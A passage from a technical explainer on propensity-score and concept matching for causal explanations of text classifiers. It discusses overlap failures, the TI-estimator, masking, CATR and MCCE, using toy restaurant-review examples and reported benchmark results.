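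Gat and colleagues mention no caliper, and they probably used none. They note that exact matching on concepts sometimes finds no match, "unlike the other baselines", which implies that propensity matching gave every query an explanation, even when the closest candidate was far away. Their general definition of a match also uses the full candidate set for each query, so one review can match many queries.

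They report no balance check either, though the data would have allowed one. The reviews have labels for all four concepts, so an analyst could easily count how often a query with good food got a match with good food.

The published text alone isn't enough to reproduce the baseline exactly, but the code should answer the remaining questions. Gat and colleagues state that they attached the code to the paper as a ZIP file, and they promised a documented public repository. The baseline did worse than random matching on the restaurant reviews, but its results are for only one particular version of propensity matching.

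### Running cost

Speed is the main practical argument for matching. Gat and colleagues timed several methods on texts of 50 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. These are the times in seconds with a single match or a single rewrite per query:

| Method | One explanation | 100 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matching | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.86 | 1.95 |
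| Rewriting with a small fine-tuned model (T5) | 0.84 | 84 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 2.45 | 245 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, examples in the prompt | 2.52 | 252 |

Embedding matching turns each text into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and picks the candidate with the most similar list. This takes 0.03 seconds. Gat and colleagues say that their other matching baselines take the same time, which would include propensity matching, but they give no separate measurement for it. The figure may be a little low for propensity matching, because exact matching, which ran three RoBERTa predictors (one for each concept other than the target), took 0.86 seconds. If the predictors account for most of that time, a method that runs one of them should take nearly 0.3 seconds.

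Both figures are far below the 2.5 seconds for ChatGPT, and embedding matching is about 80 times as fast for a single explanation. The thousandfold advantage that Gat and colleagues report appears only in batches, where a graphics processor can handle 100 queries in parallel. Finding 100 matches instead of one did not measurably change the matching methods' speed, and neither did enlarging the candidate set from 250 to 1,000 texts. Generating 100 rewrites instead of one raised ChatGPT's time to about 4.5 seconds.

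The table doesn't show how much preparation each method takes. Matching needs a set of labeled texts, and the propensity version needs a second set to train the predictor. Rewriting with a prompt needs neither. A language model might supply the labels. When Gat and colleagues trained their own embedding method on concept labels from ChatGPT instead of people, its accuracy hardly changed, but they don't report the same test for the propensity baseline.

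The preparation is worth the effort when there are many predictions or models to explain. Gat and colleagues explained five models, from small fine-tuned classifiers to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and could use the same matches for all of them.

### Two scores with one formula

In medical statistics, x usually stands for a patient's covariates, and P(T = 1 | x) is the classical propensity score. In Gat and colleagues' formula, x is the text. The two expressions look the same, but the text of a review describes the service as well as the food, so the predictor can simply read off the answer. The toy corpus shows how far apart the two scores are:

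| Food | Service | Covariate-based score | Text-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.8 | near 1 |
| good | bad | 0.8 | near 0 |
| bad | good | 0.2 | near 1 |
| bad | bad | 0.2 | near 0 |

The covariate-based score depends only on food, but if the predictor is accurate, the text-based score depends almost entirely on service, the one concept that the two reviews in a pair are supposed to differ on.

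Concept predictors can also supply a covariate-based score, with one more step. For the lobster review, the analyst runs the predictors for food, ambiance and noise, but not service, and gets positive, positive and unknown. A logistic regression fitted on the training reviews then estimates how often reviews with those three values report good service. The estimate might be 0.6, and it would be the same even if the review had praised the waiter. If the reviews already have labels for the other concepts, the analyst can use those instead and avoid the predictors' errors. If a predictor is often wrong about ambiance, groups matched on its predictions would still differ in their actual ambiance.

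Gat and colleagues tested only the text-based version. Toker and colleagues did not include propensity matching among their eight explanation methods, but two of the eight use concept predictors and account for the other concepts. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a network similar to RoBERTa, to predict the concepts. Approx selects candidates that agree with the query on every predicted concept except the target, and allows one disagreement if no perfect match exists. ConVecs joins the predicted probabilities for all concepts into one vector and selects the candidates whose vectors point in the most similar direction. For restaurant reviews, that vector would have twelve numbers, three for each concept. Both methods average over three matches.

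ConVecs also handles ambiguous text better than exact matching does. If a review says that the food was "fine, I suppose", a predictor might score it 0.5 positive and 0.4 negative. Approx reduces these scores to one value, whereas ConVecs can match the review with another lukewarm one. However, ConVecs has no equivalent of the balance theorem, since closeness on twelve numbers is only a plausible measure of similarity.

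### Concepts with three values

The theory of the propensity score in its original form covers a treatment that people either get or don't get. Service in the restaurant reviews has three values, and some concepts in Toker and colleagues' data, such as a nurse's department, have four. The usual extension is the *generalized propensity score*, which has one entry for each value of the treatment:

r_k(C) = P(T = k | C)

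For service, the predictor gives the probabilities r₊, r₋ and r_? for positive, negative and unknown. They add up to 1, so two of them determine the third. Matching reviews on all three probabilities balances the three groups, by the same argument as in the case of two values. Matching on r₊ alone balances the reviews with positive service against the negative and unknown ones combined, but the negative ones on their own can still look quite different from the positive ones.

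Suppose there are 100 reviews with good food and 100 with bad food, and service is distributed like this:

| Food | Positive service | Negative service | Service not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| bad | 40 | 50 | 10 |

All 200 reviews have r₊ = 0.4, so a program that matches on r₊ treats them as interchangeable. Half of the 80 reviews with positive service have good food, compared with a sixth of the 60 with negative service. If the program pairs each negative review with a random positive one, the proportion with good food is on average 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 higher among the matches than among the queries. Food has a weight of 0.5 in the toy formula for f, so this difference adds 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 to the estimated effect of service, which comes out as 0.37 instead of 0.20.

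There are two simple remedies. An analyst who wants to compare negative with positive service can leave out the reviews that don't mention it and use the score for the remaining pair of values:

r₊(C) / [r₊(C) + r₋(C)]

This is 40/50 = 0.8 for good food and 40/90 = 0.44 for bad food, so the program no longer mixes the two. The estimate is again 0.20. For a query with negative service, matching on two entries of the list at once also works, but it requires a distance in two dimensions.

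Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the average output for each value separately and then subtract. Matching all 200 reviews to positive ones on r₊ gives an average of 0.65, since half the matches have good food, the same share as in the full set of reviews. Matching all 200 to negative ones on r₋ gives 0.45, so the difference is 0.20. This works for the average effect, where errors for good-food and bad-food reviews can cancel, but it doesn't explain any single review.

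Gat and colleagues' formula contains only the probability of the target value t', so their baseline appears to use the same score for a change from negative to positive service as for a change from unknown to positive. A neural predictor can easily give a score for a specific pair of values, because the third number cancels out of the softmax and leaves 1 / [1 + exp(z₋ − z₊)]. This score would match the pair being compared, but it would still be computed from the text and have all the problems that come with that.

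### Earlier studies that matched on words

Researchers matched texts to study single words before anyone matched them to explain a concept's effect on a classifier. Michael Paul's *Feature selection as causal inference* (2017) established this approach. According to Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, Paul used each word in turn as the treatment. Documents that contain the word are the treated group, the other words are the covariates, and the outcome is the document's label, such as whether a movie review is positive. Paul matched documents on the propensity score and tested whether the labels differed between the matched groups. He then used the words that passed the test as the input of a classifier.

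Shan and colleagues doubted that a propensity score could handle thousands of words as covariates. Their algorithm removes the treatment word from each document, compresses the remaining words into a few dozen dimensions, and matches documents directly on the compressed version. The compression can be done with, for instance, a topic model, which describes a document by its mixture of topics. In this respect the word-level studies are closer to the classical method than the concept-level baseline is, because their matching variables exclude the treatment.

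The test used 50 simulated datasets with about 3,000 features each, and measured how often a method ranked a feature that influenced the label above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. Propensity matching scored 0.55 and a standard correlational method 0.51. Matching after compression to 50 dimensions scored 0.68, but 50 was the true number of dimensions in the simulation, and the same method with 10 dimensions scored 0.54. With perfect pairs the score was 0.78, so most of the possible improvement would come from finding better matches.

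The results on real texts are less informative. With 400 movie reviews, the topic-model version reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.655, against 0.651 for both propensity matching and using every word. The gap was larger on 54 State of the Union addresses, where the task was to predict whether the president's approval rating would rise (0.783 against 0.721). Classification accuracy is an odd test for a causal method, because a word that merely accompanies good reviews can help a classifier as much as a word that makes a review good.

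The significance test as printed also has a problem. McNemar's test, which Shan and colleagues took from Paul, should compare the number of pairs in which only the document with the word is positive with the number in which only its match is positive. Their formula instead compares the number of negative documents that contain the word with the number of positive documents that don't. If 90 of 100 documents with the word are positive and 90 of their 100 matches are negative, both counts are 10 and the statistic is zero, even though documents with the word are positive far more often than their matches. The error may be in the write-up rather than in the experiments.

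Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, gave up the propensity score altogether. They removed the word from its sentence, turned the five words on either side into an embedding, and looked for the most similar context around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" found "it's rare to see a movie that", and the first sentence was positive while the second was negative. A sentence about the direction of Spielberg found one about the direction of somebody called Kevin, and both were positive. The estimated effect of a word is the average difference in label over all such pairs:

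τ_w = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where s is a sentence with the word, s* is its match and y is the label, 1 or −1.

Wang and Culotta found that this effect estimate wasn't enough to separate genuine words such as "refreshing" from spurious ones such as "Spielberg", because some words had only poor matches. So they had people label 113 to 264 words per dataset as spurious or genuine, then trained a small classifier on the effect estimate and measures of match quality, such as the similarity of the closest contexts. On four datasets, it ranked a genuine word above a spurious one 66% to 82% of the time. For movie reviews, average match similarity had a larger weight than the effect estimate (1.3 against 0.8). This is a good reason to record how close each match is, and a propensity baseline that always returns a match, however distant, discards that information.

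Removing the seemingly spurious words from a sentiment classifier improved its performance on sentences where such a word pointed to the wrong label, by up to 20 points for movie reviews and 30 for book reviews. Performance fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word pointed to the right label.

All three studies are about which words truly affect a label that people gave. Explaining a classifier is a different task and can give the opposite answer. In Wang and Culotta's movie data, a simple classifier gave more weight to "seagal", after the action star Steven Seagal, than to "failure". The name is a spurious sign of a bad review, so a method that looks for real causes of the label should discard it, but a faithful explanation of the classifier has to report that it matters a great deal. Replacing the label y with the output of f in the formula for τ_w would give an estimate of the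 word's effect on the classifier. Matching is hardly needed for a single word, though, because anyone can delete "seagal" from a sentence and run the classifier again, whereas a concept such as good service is harder to delete.

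## When the text already states the concept

An accurate concept predictor gives almost every review a text-based score near 0 or 1, so overlap fails no matter how varied the restaurants are. The balance theorem still holds, but it concerns units with equal scores, and at a score of 0 or 1 only one of the two groups has any units.

A milder form of this problem occurs with ordinary data. Investigators often add covariates to make unmeasured confounding less plausible, but overlap is harder to satisfy with more covariates (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017, *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*). A text is the extreme case because it also records the treatment itself. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off for embeddings. An expressive embedding predicts the treatment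 perfectly and leaves no overlap, while a weak one misses some of the confounding.

### Why a better predictor makes matching harder

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, proved a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let e be the probability of the treatment given whatever a model extracts from the text. Let R be the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when guessing the treatment from the same information. Then for any margin α between 0 and 1/2,

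P(α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α) ≤ R / α

For a text with score e, the best guess is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. This is at least α for every text in the middle band, so the band's contribution to R is at least α times its share of the texts. Its share therefore can't exceed R/α.

A predictor's error rate on new texts is an upper limit for R. If the predictor confuses good and bad service in 1% of new reviews, at most 10% of reviews can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. If it does so in 0.1%, at most 1% can. This bound applies to true probabilities, and a badly calibrated network may return 0.6 for a review that leaves no doubt about the service. A more accurate concept predictor is always better for filtering out failed rewrites, but it means fewer comparable reviews for propensity matching.

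### The lukewarm match

Without a caliper, the matching program returns a match even when no candidate has a similar score. Suppose that a review praises the food but complains of a rude waiter, and that both candidates labeled "good service" also praise the food. The toy formula for f can cover lukewarm service if it counts as 0.5:

| Review | Text-based score | Service | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
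| query: rude waiter | 0.03 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "friendly, attentive" | 0.98 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "service was fine once we got a table" | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The program picks the lukewarm review because 0.55 is closer to 0.03 than 0.98 is. The estimated effect is 0.10, half the true 0.20, even though the food is the same in all three reviews. If the second candidate's label is wrong and the diner was complaining, f returns 0.7 and the estimated effect is zero.

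This example is deduced from the matching rule using invented numbers and is not a published finding. It should still apply fairly widely, because every candidate has the target value and the query doesn't. The candidate with the closest score is therefore usually the least typical example of the target value. For a change from good to bad service, that would be the mildest complaint. The shrinkage isn't certain in any one case, since a predictor may also give a low score to an enthusiastic review with an ironic sentence, and f may not make the same mistake.

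The same rule can also undo the adjustment for food. If all 50 bad-service reviews in the toy corpus score lower than every candidate, they all get the same match. Suppose this match has lukewarm service. If it has good food, the estimated effect is 0.10 for the 10 queries with good food and 0.60 for the 40 with bad food, averaging 0.50. If it has bad food, the average is zero. The estimate for the whole corpus then depends on one diner's opinion of the food. Averaging over ten matches makes the result less erratic, but all ten still come from the low-scoring end of the candidate set.

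A caliper would expose the problem. The query and the lukewarm review are 3.7 units apart on the logit scale, so a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations would accept the pair only if the logits had a standard deviation above 18. With an accurate predictor, nearly every query would go unmatched, though that is better than giving a wrong explanation.

### Gui and Veitch's solution

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) studies the problem for human readers. One example question is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's politeness is the treatment T, and the reader's response Y corresponds to the output of f. The text shows whether the email is polite, so adjusting for the whole text violates overlap.

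Their solution starts by dividing the text into three parts, where Z stands for the other properties that the writer had in mind. The examples here are for a restaurant review:

- X_T depends only on the treatment ("rude waiter").
- X_Z depends only on the other properties ("excellent lobster").
- X_TZ depends on both ("my soup was cold by the time he remembered us").

Only X_Z and X_TZ can confound the comparison. X_T is what makes the treatment perfectly predictable, and an analyst can discard it without losing any confounding information. Gui and Veitch then define the effect of interest as a *controlled direct effect*:

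CDE = E[ E(Y | X_TZ, X_Z, do(T = 1)) − E(Y | X_TZ, X_Z, do(T = 0)) ]

The outer average covers the texts with T = 1. The cold-soup sentence stays in place while the treatment changes, so the CDE excludes any effect of service that passes through such sentences, which the CaCE would include.

Nobody knows which words belong to which part. Gui and Veitch get around this with the expected outcome for a given text and treatment, Q(t, X) = E(Y | T = t, X). In their causal graph, X_T influences the reader only by conveying T. Once T is known, Q therefore depends only on X_TZ and X_Z, and two numbers summarize everything that needs adjustment:

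η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

Their identification theorem has three conditions. The causal graph must be correct, the reader must always perceive the treatment that the writer intended, and the two remaining parts must leave the treatment uncertain, so that 0 < P(T = 1 | X_TZ, X_Z) < 1. Then

CDE = E[ E(Y | η(X), T = 1) − E(Y | η(X), T = 0) ]

again averaged over texts with T = 1. The two remaining parts block every back-door path, so ordinary conditioning can replace the do-operation. Overlap holds because η is computed from those parts alone. The probability of treatment given η is an average of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it also lies strictly between them.

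In the toy corpus, η is (0.7, 0.9) for every review with good food and (0.2, 0.4) for every review with bad food, regardless of the service. The probability of good service given η is 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, the same as the covariate-based score.

The *treatment-ignorant estimator*, or TI-estimator, applies the theorem in three steps:

1. Train a copy of DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict Y from the text. It has one output for T = 0 and another for T = 1, because a network with a single output could ignore T and read the answer from the text. A third output predicts T. It serves only to make the network retain confounding information during training. The analyst divides the data into folds, so each text gets its predictions Q̂₀ and Q̂₁ from a network that did not train on it.
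2. Estimate the propensity score ĝ from the two numbers Q̂₀ and Q̂₁ instead of the text.
3. Combine the predictions and the scores:

τ̂ = (1/n₁) · [ Σ over texts with T = 1 of (Y − Q̂₀) − Σ over texts with T = 0 of (Y − Q̂₀) · ĝ / (1 − ĝ) ]

Here n₁ is the number of texts with T = 1. The first sum compares their outcomes with the outcomes predicted for them without the treatment. The second corrects errors in those predictions using the untreated texts, giving more weight to those that resemble treated ones.

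The correction makes the estimator less sensitive to a poor outcome model. Q̂ alone gives valid confidence intervals only if its error shrinks faster than 1/√n. With the correction, that error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in Q̂ and ĝ. For 10,000 texts, ignoring constants, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1.

### How well the estimator works

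Gui and Veitch tested it on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. Treated reviews had five stars, control reviews had one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome so that the true effect was 1 or 0, with two levels of confounding and two of noise. The ranges below cover all eight combinations. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

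| Method | Absolute bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 1.07–2.15 | not reported |
| Outcome model alone | 0.08–0.56 | 0–2% |
| TI-estimator | 0.00–0.11 | 57–87% |
| TI-estimator, scores from nearest neighbors | 0.14–0.37 | 0–39% |
| Weighting by the score alone | 0.08–1.84 | 0–90% |

The TI-estimator had less bias than the outcome model in seven of the eight settings. Its intervals were still too narrow, which Gui and Veitch attribute to errors in Q̂. When they kept only the half of the simulated datasets with the most accurate outcome predictions, coverage came close to 95%. The last row, weighting by the score alone, is the most relevant to propensity matching because neither method has an outcome model to correct the score's errors. Weighting was sometimes off by more than the largest true effect in the experiment, even with a score that avoids the overlap problem in theory.

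They also applied the estimator to consumers' complaints to a US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the probability by 20 points (confidence interval 17 to 23). That agrees with intuition, but the true effect is unknown.

An independent test was much less favorable. Neubrander and colleagues used about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, with positive or negative sentiment words as the treatment and simulated outcomes. Only 2% to 6% of the TI-estimator's propensity scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, and at least 85% were exactly 0 or 1. They had to trim or cap the scores to get stable estimates. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, the best version had a mean squared error of 0.024, no better than the raw difference's 0.023. With a continuous outcome,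 it reduced the error from 0.367 to 0.025. Part of the failure may be due to their use of a random forest to compute the scores, since Gui and Veitch had already found that the choice of score model matters a lot. Still, the test shows that a two-number summary learned from the full text can encode the treatment.

### When the treatment is not in the text

Overlap can also seem to fail when the text never mentions the treatment. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) studies hospital notes, where the treatment might be intravenous fluids. The hospital's records show who received them, and the notes are used only to adjust for how ill the patients were. Zhang and Cai say a text has an *observational-level positivity violation* when its estimated propensity score is near 0 or 1 but its true confounders give a moderate score.

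They demonstrated this with a simulation in which treatment depended on a single hidden confounder, with good overlap by design. The analyst saw only many sparse proxies for the confounder, like the words in a text. The estimated propensity scores moved toward 0 and 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 grew as the number of proxies increased.

Their remedy, Confounding-Aware Token Rationalization (CATR), gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and predicts treatment and outcome from the weighted text. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes weights spread over many tokens. It also penalizes statistical dependence between the errors of the treatment and outcome predictions. Under assumptions about the noise in the outcome, these errors should be independent if the selected words capture all the confounding. Dependence therefore shows that the selection missed some confounding,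 although an incomplete selection can also produce independent errors.

In their main test, Zhang and Cai took real notes on intensive-care patients with sepsis and simulated treatments and outcomes from keywords such as "shock" and "infection". All methods used the same medical language model. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions. The combined estimator adds an outcome model to the weights, as in Gui and Veitch's third step.

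| Method | Scores beyond 0.03 or 0.97 | Error, weighting | Error, combined | Coverage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 1.19 | 0.32 | 85% |
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 1.39 | 0.35 | 87.5% |
| DIVA | 1.5% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 72% |
| CATR | 10.7% | 0.70 | 0.26 | 90% |

DIVA had the fewest extreme scores but the largest error with the combined estimator, so moderate scores don't guarantee a good adjustment. Removing CATR's dependence penalty raised its share of extreme scores to 17.4%, and removing the sparsity penalty as well raised it to 29.6%, about the same as the older methods.

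CATR works when the confounding is concentrated in a few words. Token selection reduced the weighting error from 0.26 to 0.17 when the confounding came from a 43-word vocabulary, but raised it from 0.13 to 0.29 when the confounding was spread over the whole note. In an analysis of real treatments and readmissions that combined notes with 40 structured variables, CATR reduced the share of extreme scores from 24% to zero. Zhang and Cai treat this as evidence of stability rather than accuracy, since the true effect is unknown.

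Restaurant reviews pose a different problem. A nurse's note about low blood pressure leaves real doubt about whether the patient will get fluids, so the true score is moderate and the estimate goes wrong because the sample is too small for so many words. A review with a rude waiter in it leaves no doubt about the service, and more data only makes the predictor surer. CATR would probably make things worse here. It rewards accurate treatment predictions, so it would select "rude" and "friendly". If those words predict the treatment perfectly, the prediction errors are all zero. A constant is independent of everything, so the dependence penalty would find nothing wrong. (This too is a deduction, as Zhang and Cai did not test such a case.)

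### Keeping the concept out of the score

Neubrander and colleagues propose *masking* for text that states the treatment, which means removing the words that define the treatment before a model computes the propensity score. They prove that masking preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the confounders. The score from the masked text is then an average of true propensity scores, so it stays within their range.

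A test of masking used simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5 and a topic model to supply the adjustment variables. Compared with using the full text, masking reduced the share of propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. It also reduced the bias of a weighted estimate from 0.090 to 0.009. The raw difference had a bias of 0.110.

Removing everything that predicts the treatment doesn't work. Neubrander and colleagues also tried LEACE, which erases all linear traces of a concept from a representation. The propensity scores became moderate, but the bias returned to 0.110, about the same as with no adjustment. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so LEACE had erased them too. Feldman and colleagues also remove treatment information from embeddings, and they report clear improvements over using the full embeddings. But they generate their texts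 by steering a language model toward a feature, so the only confounding comes from side effects of the steering. Their result may not carry over to reviews in which food and service were correlated from the start.

Masking is harder with a language model because a placeholder still shows where a word was. If only treated texts contain words from the list, the placeholders reveal which texts were treated. Neubrander and colleagues therefore trained DistilBERT on masked text but applied it to the original text, and added a penalty for scores outside 0.1 to 0.9. On the health-product reviews, 87% to 98% of the scores then stayed inside that range. With a yes-or-no outcome, the bias fell from 0.15 to 0.03 under weak confounding and from 0.23 to 0.10 under strong confounding. The penalty also helped without masking, which is useful when there is no word list, but the error was larger than with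 masking in three of the four settings.

To explain a classifier f, an analyst could mask the passages that reveal the concept before giving the text to the concept predictor, and still give f the original. The masked text would keep information about unlabeled confounders, such as hints about a restaurant's prices. But the passages can be hard to find, because good service has no fixed vocabulary. A diner who writes "we left no tip" has reported on the service without mentioning it. A language model could find and delete such passages, but it would have to process every new query, and matching would lose most of its speed advantage. If the model is processing every query anyway, it could rewrite the passages instead, which avoids the overlap problem. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses rewriting to estimate effects even when one of the two groups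 is missing from the data.

The TI-estimator is a poor fit for other reasons. It needs a new network for every model being explained, and it is designed to estimate an average effect rather than the effect for one review. It also assumes that the words in X_T matter only because they convey the concept. That may be nearly true for a human reader, but a classifier can easily respond differently to "rude waiter" and "the waiter was rude to us".

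The simplest remedy is the covariate-based score, which uses only the other concepts. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) requires overlap only given the smallest set of covariates that removes the confounding, which supports this choice because the words about the waiter aren't in that set. In the lukewarm example, the query and both candidates have the same food, so all three reviews have the same score and the lukewarm candidate is no longer the closer match. Averaging over the tied candidates gives an effect of 0.15, and the estimate would approach 0.20 in a corpus where most reviews labeled "good service" are plainly positive.

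This remedy adjusts only for concepts that somebody has labeled or that a predictor can detect reliably, and predictors can pick up correlated concepts by mistake. It also doesn't help if good food and good service always occur together, because no reviews mention one without the other.

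## What equal scores leave unbalanced when concepts are confounded

The covariate-based score avoids the overlap problem because it leaves out what a text says about the target concept. But even if every score is correct, two reviews with the same score can describe very different meals.

### Right on average, wrong for each review

Suppose that ambiance also affects the explained model's output:

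f = 0.1 + 0.2 · Service + 0.5 · Food + 0.1 · Ambiance

Suppose too that good service is equally common in reviews with good food and bad ambiance and in reviews with bad food and good ambiance. Both kinds then have the same propensity score, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them. A matching program might pair two bad-service queries like this:

| Query (bad service) | Output | Match (good service) | Output | Estimated effect |
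|---|---|---|---|---|
| good food, bad ambiance | 0.6 | bad food, good ambiance | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| bad food, good ambiance | 0.2 | good food, bad ambiance | 0.8 | +0.6 |

The average is 0.2, the true effect, but both individual explanations are wrong. From the first, the restaurant's owner would conclude that a friendlier waiter lowers the rating, and the second shows three times the true benefit.

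This is the canceling that Wan describes, and it can also be understood through regression. Holding the score fixed splits the covariates into the score and a remainder that is independent of the treatment. For a single review, that remainder is the entire error. Here the error is 0.4 in either direction, which is the difference between the weights of food and ambiance.

Wan also stresses that balance is a large-sample property. In the example, suppose that the queries and the candidates are each split evenly between the two kinds, and that the program chooses at random among candidates with equal scores. A single pair then gives the right answer half the time and is off by 0.4 the other half. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.28 for one pair, 0.09 for the average of ten independent pairs and 0.03 for the average of 100.

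Top-K matching helps less because it averages over candidates while the query stays the same. With many tied candidates, the average output of the matches approaches 0.6, so the estimate approaches 0.0 for the first query and 0.4 for the second. This halves both errors, but more matches won't reduce them further, because the candidates represent the average review with that score rather than the query itself.

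King and Nielsen point out that equal scores can leave covariates unbalanced once there are two of them, and that the problem gets worse with more. To explain a single review, an analyst can require the matched review to agree on food and use the score only for the other concepts. Any remaining error in the example then comes from ambiance, which changes the output by at most 0.1.

### When a service predictor responds to food

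A text-based score has a further problem when concepts are correlated. If well-run restaurants in the training reviews have both good food and good service, a concept predictor for service also learns to use words about food.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with probing classifiers, small classifiers trained to detect a concept in another network's internal representation. In one test, the representation did not contain the concept. The classifier was right about half the time, as it should be, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, but its accuracy rose as the correlation between the two increased, falsely suggesting that the concept was present. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also finds that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept. A fully fine-tuned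 RoBERTa predictor can learn the real evidence more easily than a small probe can, but ordinary training doesn't penalize it for relying on those accompanying features instead.

Even a slight reliance on food can decide which review becomes the match. In the toy corpus, let the logit of the text-based score be +4 for good service and −4 for bad, and let food add or subtract 1 (invented figures):

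| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Logit of the score | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | +5 | 0.9 |
| bad | good | 10 | +3 | 0.4 |
| good | bad | 10 | −3 | 0.7 |
| bad | bad | 40 | −5 | 0.2 |

For any bad-service query, the closest good-service candidates are those at +3, which have bad food. The 40 queries with bad food get the correct estimate, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The 10 with good food get 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The average is 0.10, half the true effect. Random matching gives 0.50. All of the error comes from the 20% of queries that combine good food with bad service. These are arguably the reviews that most need an explanation, and they include the lobster review. Matching in the other direction, from good service to bad, also gives an average of 0.10.

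Leakage of food into the service score helps here, reducing the average absolute error for a single query from 0.34 with random matching to 0.10. If the predictor ignored food, all good-service candidates would get the same score, so the choice among them would be random and the estimate would go back to 0.50. If food had more than twice as much weight as service in the logit, every query would get a match with the right food, and the estimate would be exactly 0.20. The service predictor would then in effect be predicting food, so it would work as a crude covariate-based score.

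Leakage distorts the estimate when the correlation between concepts differs between the predictor's training data and the reviews being matched. Suppose an analyst uses the same predictor on a corpus where food and service are unrelated, with 25 reviews of each kind. Random matching gives the right average, 0.20, but matching with the leaking predictor gives −0.05. Gat and colleagues drew their training reviews and candidates from the same dataset, so the correlations should have been about the same in both. Leakage alone therefore doesn't explain why their propensity baseline did worse than random matching.

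The covariate-based score has a similar problem if the other concepts come from predictors instead of human labels. Suppose a food predictor relies on words about service and mislabels half of the reviews in the toy example where food and service differ in quality. It then labels five reviews with good food and bad service as bad food, and five with bad food and good service as good food. Matching on the predicted food quality gives an average effect of 0.14 instead of 0.20.

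### Concepts that almost always occur together

If food and service agree in 98 of 100 reviews, with 49 reviews good on both and 49 bad on both, the covariate-based score for good service is 0.98 when the food is good and 0.02 when it is bad. Overlap technically holds, but all 49 queries with bad food and bad service have only one possible match, the review with bad food and good service. If that review's praise of the waiter was sarcastic, all 49 explanations are wrong.

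With perfect agreement, that review doesn't exist either. Exact matching on concepts would return no match, so the analyst would at least see the problem. The text-based baseline would return a review with good food and good service, giving an estimated effect of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which attributes the whole effect of food to service.

In medicine, when a combination is missing, the question usually can't be answered from the data. A text classifier is easier to study because it accepts any text, including an invented review with terrible food and a charming waiter. But the analyst then has to trust that the invented review is realistic, and f may behave strangely on a combination that was rare or absent in training. Gat and colleagues suggest enriching the candidate set in future work.

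### Concepts that nobody recorded

Balancing the recorded concepts doesn't guarantee balance in the others. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, study what this does to concept explanations. They assume that the explained model's output is a weighted sum of all the concepts, and argue that leaving some of them out can bias the estimated weights of the rest. When one concept is missing, the standard formula for this bias is

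estimated weight = true weight + (weight of the missing concept) × (gap in the missing concept)

where the gap is the difference in how common the missing concept is between the reviews with good and bad service. If food is missing from the toy corpus, the formula gives service a weight of 0.50, the same as the raw difference.

After reviews are matched on the recorded concepts, a hidden concept can still bias the estimate. The bias is the hidden concept's effect on f multiplied by the remaining difference in how common it is between the two groups. Suppose an expensive restaurant raises f by 0.1, and among otherwise similar reviews, expensive restaurants are 30 percentage points more common when the service is good. Price then adds 0.03 to the estimated effect of service. An analyst can also use the formula in reverse to work out how strong a hidden concept would have to be to overturn an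 explanation.

MCCE, short for Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer, is Gao and Chen's attempt to make up for missing concepts. It starts with a numerical representation H of the texts, taken from a language model, and removes everything that the recorded concepts C can predict linearly:

C_pseudo = (I − P)H, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

I is the identity matrix. The remainder gives *pseudo-concepts*, which have no linear relation to the recorded concepts. A linear model then predicts f's output from both kinds of concept. To explain a review, MCCE changes the target concept in this model and subtracts the actual output f(x) from the new prediction.

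Gao and Chen tested it on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, hiding one or two of the four concepts in every possible combination. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between the estimated effects and the effects from human-edited reviews, first with one concept hidden and then with two. In this test, Approx matches only on the recorded concepts, while the S-Learner uses them to predict f's output. The Causal Proxy Model needs edited reviews because it is trained to reproduce f's output on them.

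| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 1.52 / 1.52 | 1.48 / 1.48 | 1.32 / 1.32 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 / 1.29 | 1.15 / 1.30 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Causal Proxy Model | 0.98 / 1.01 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| MCCE | 0.99 / 1.02 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.82 |

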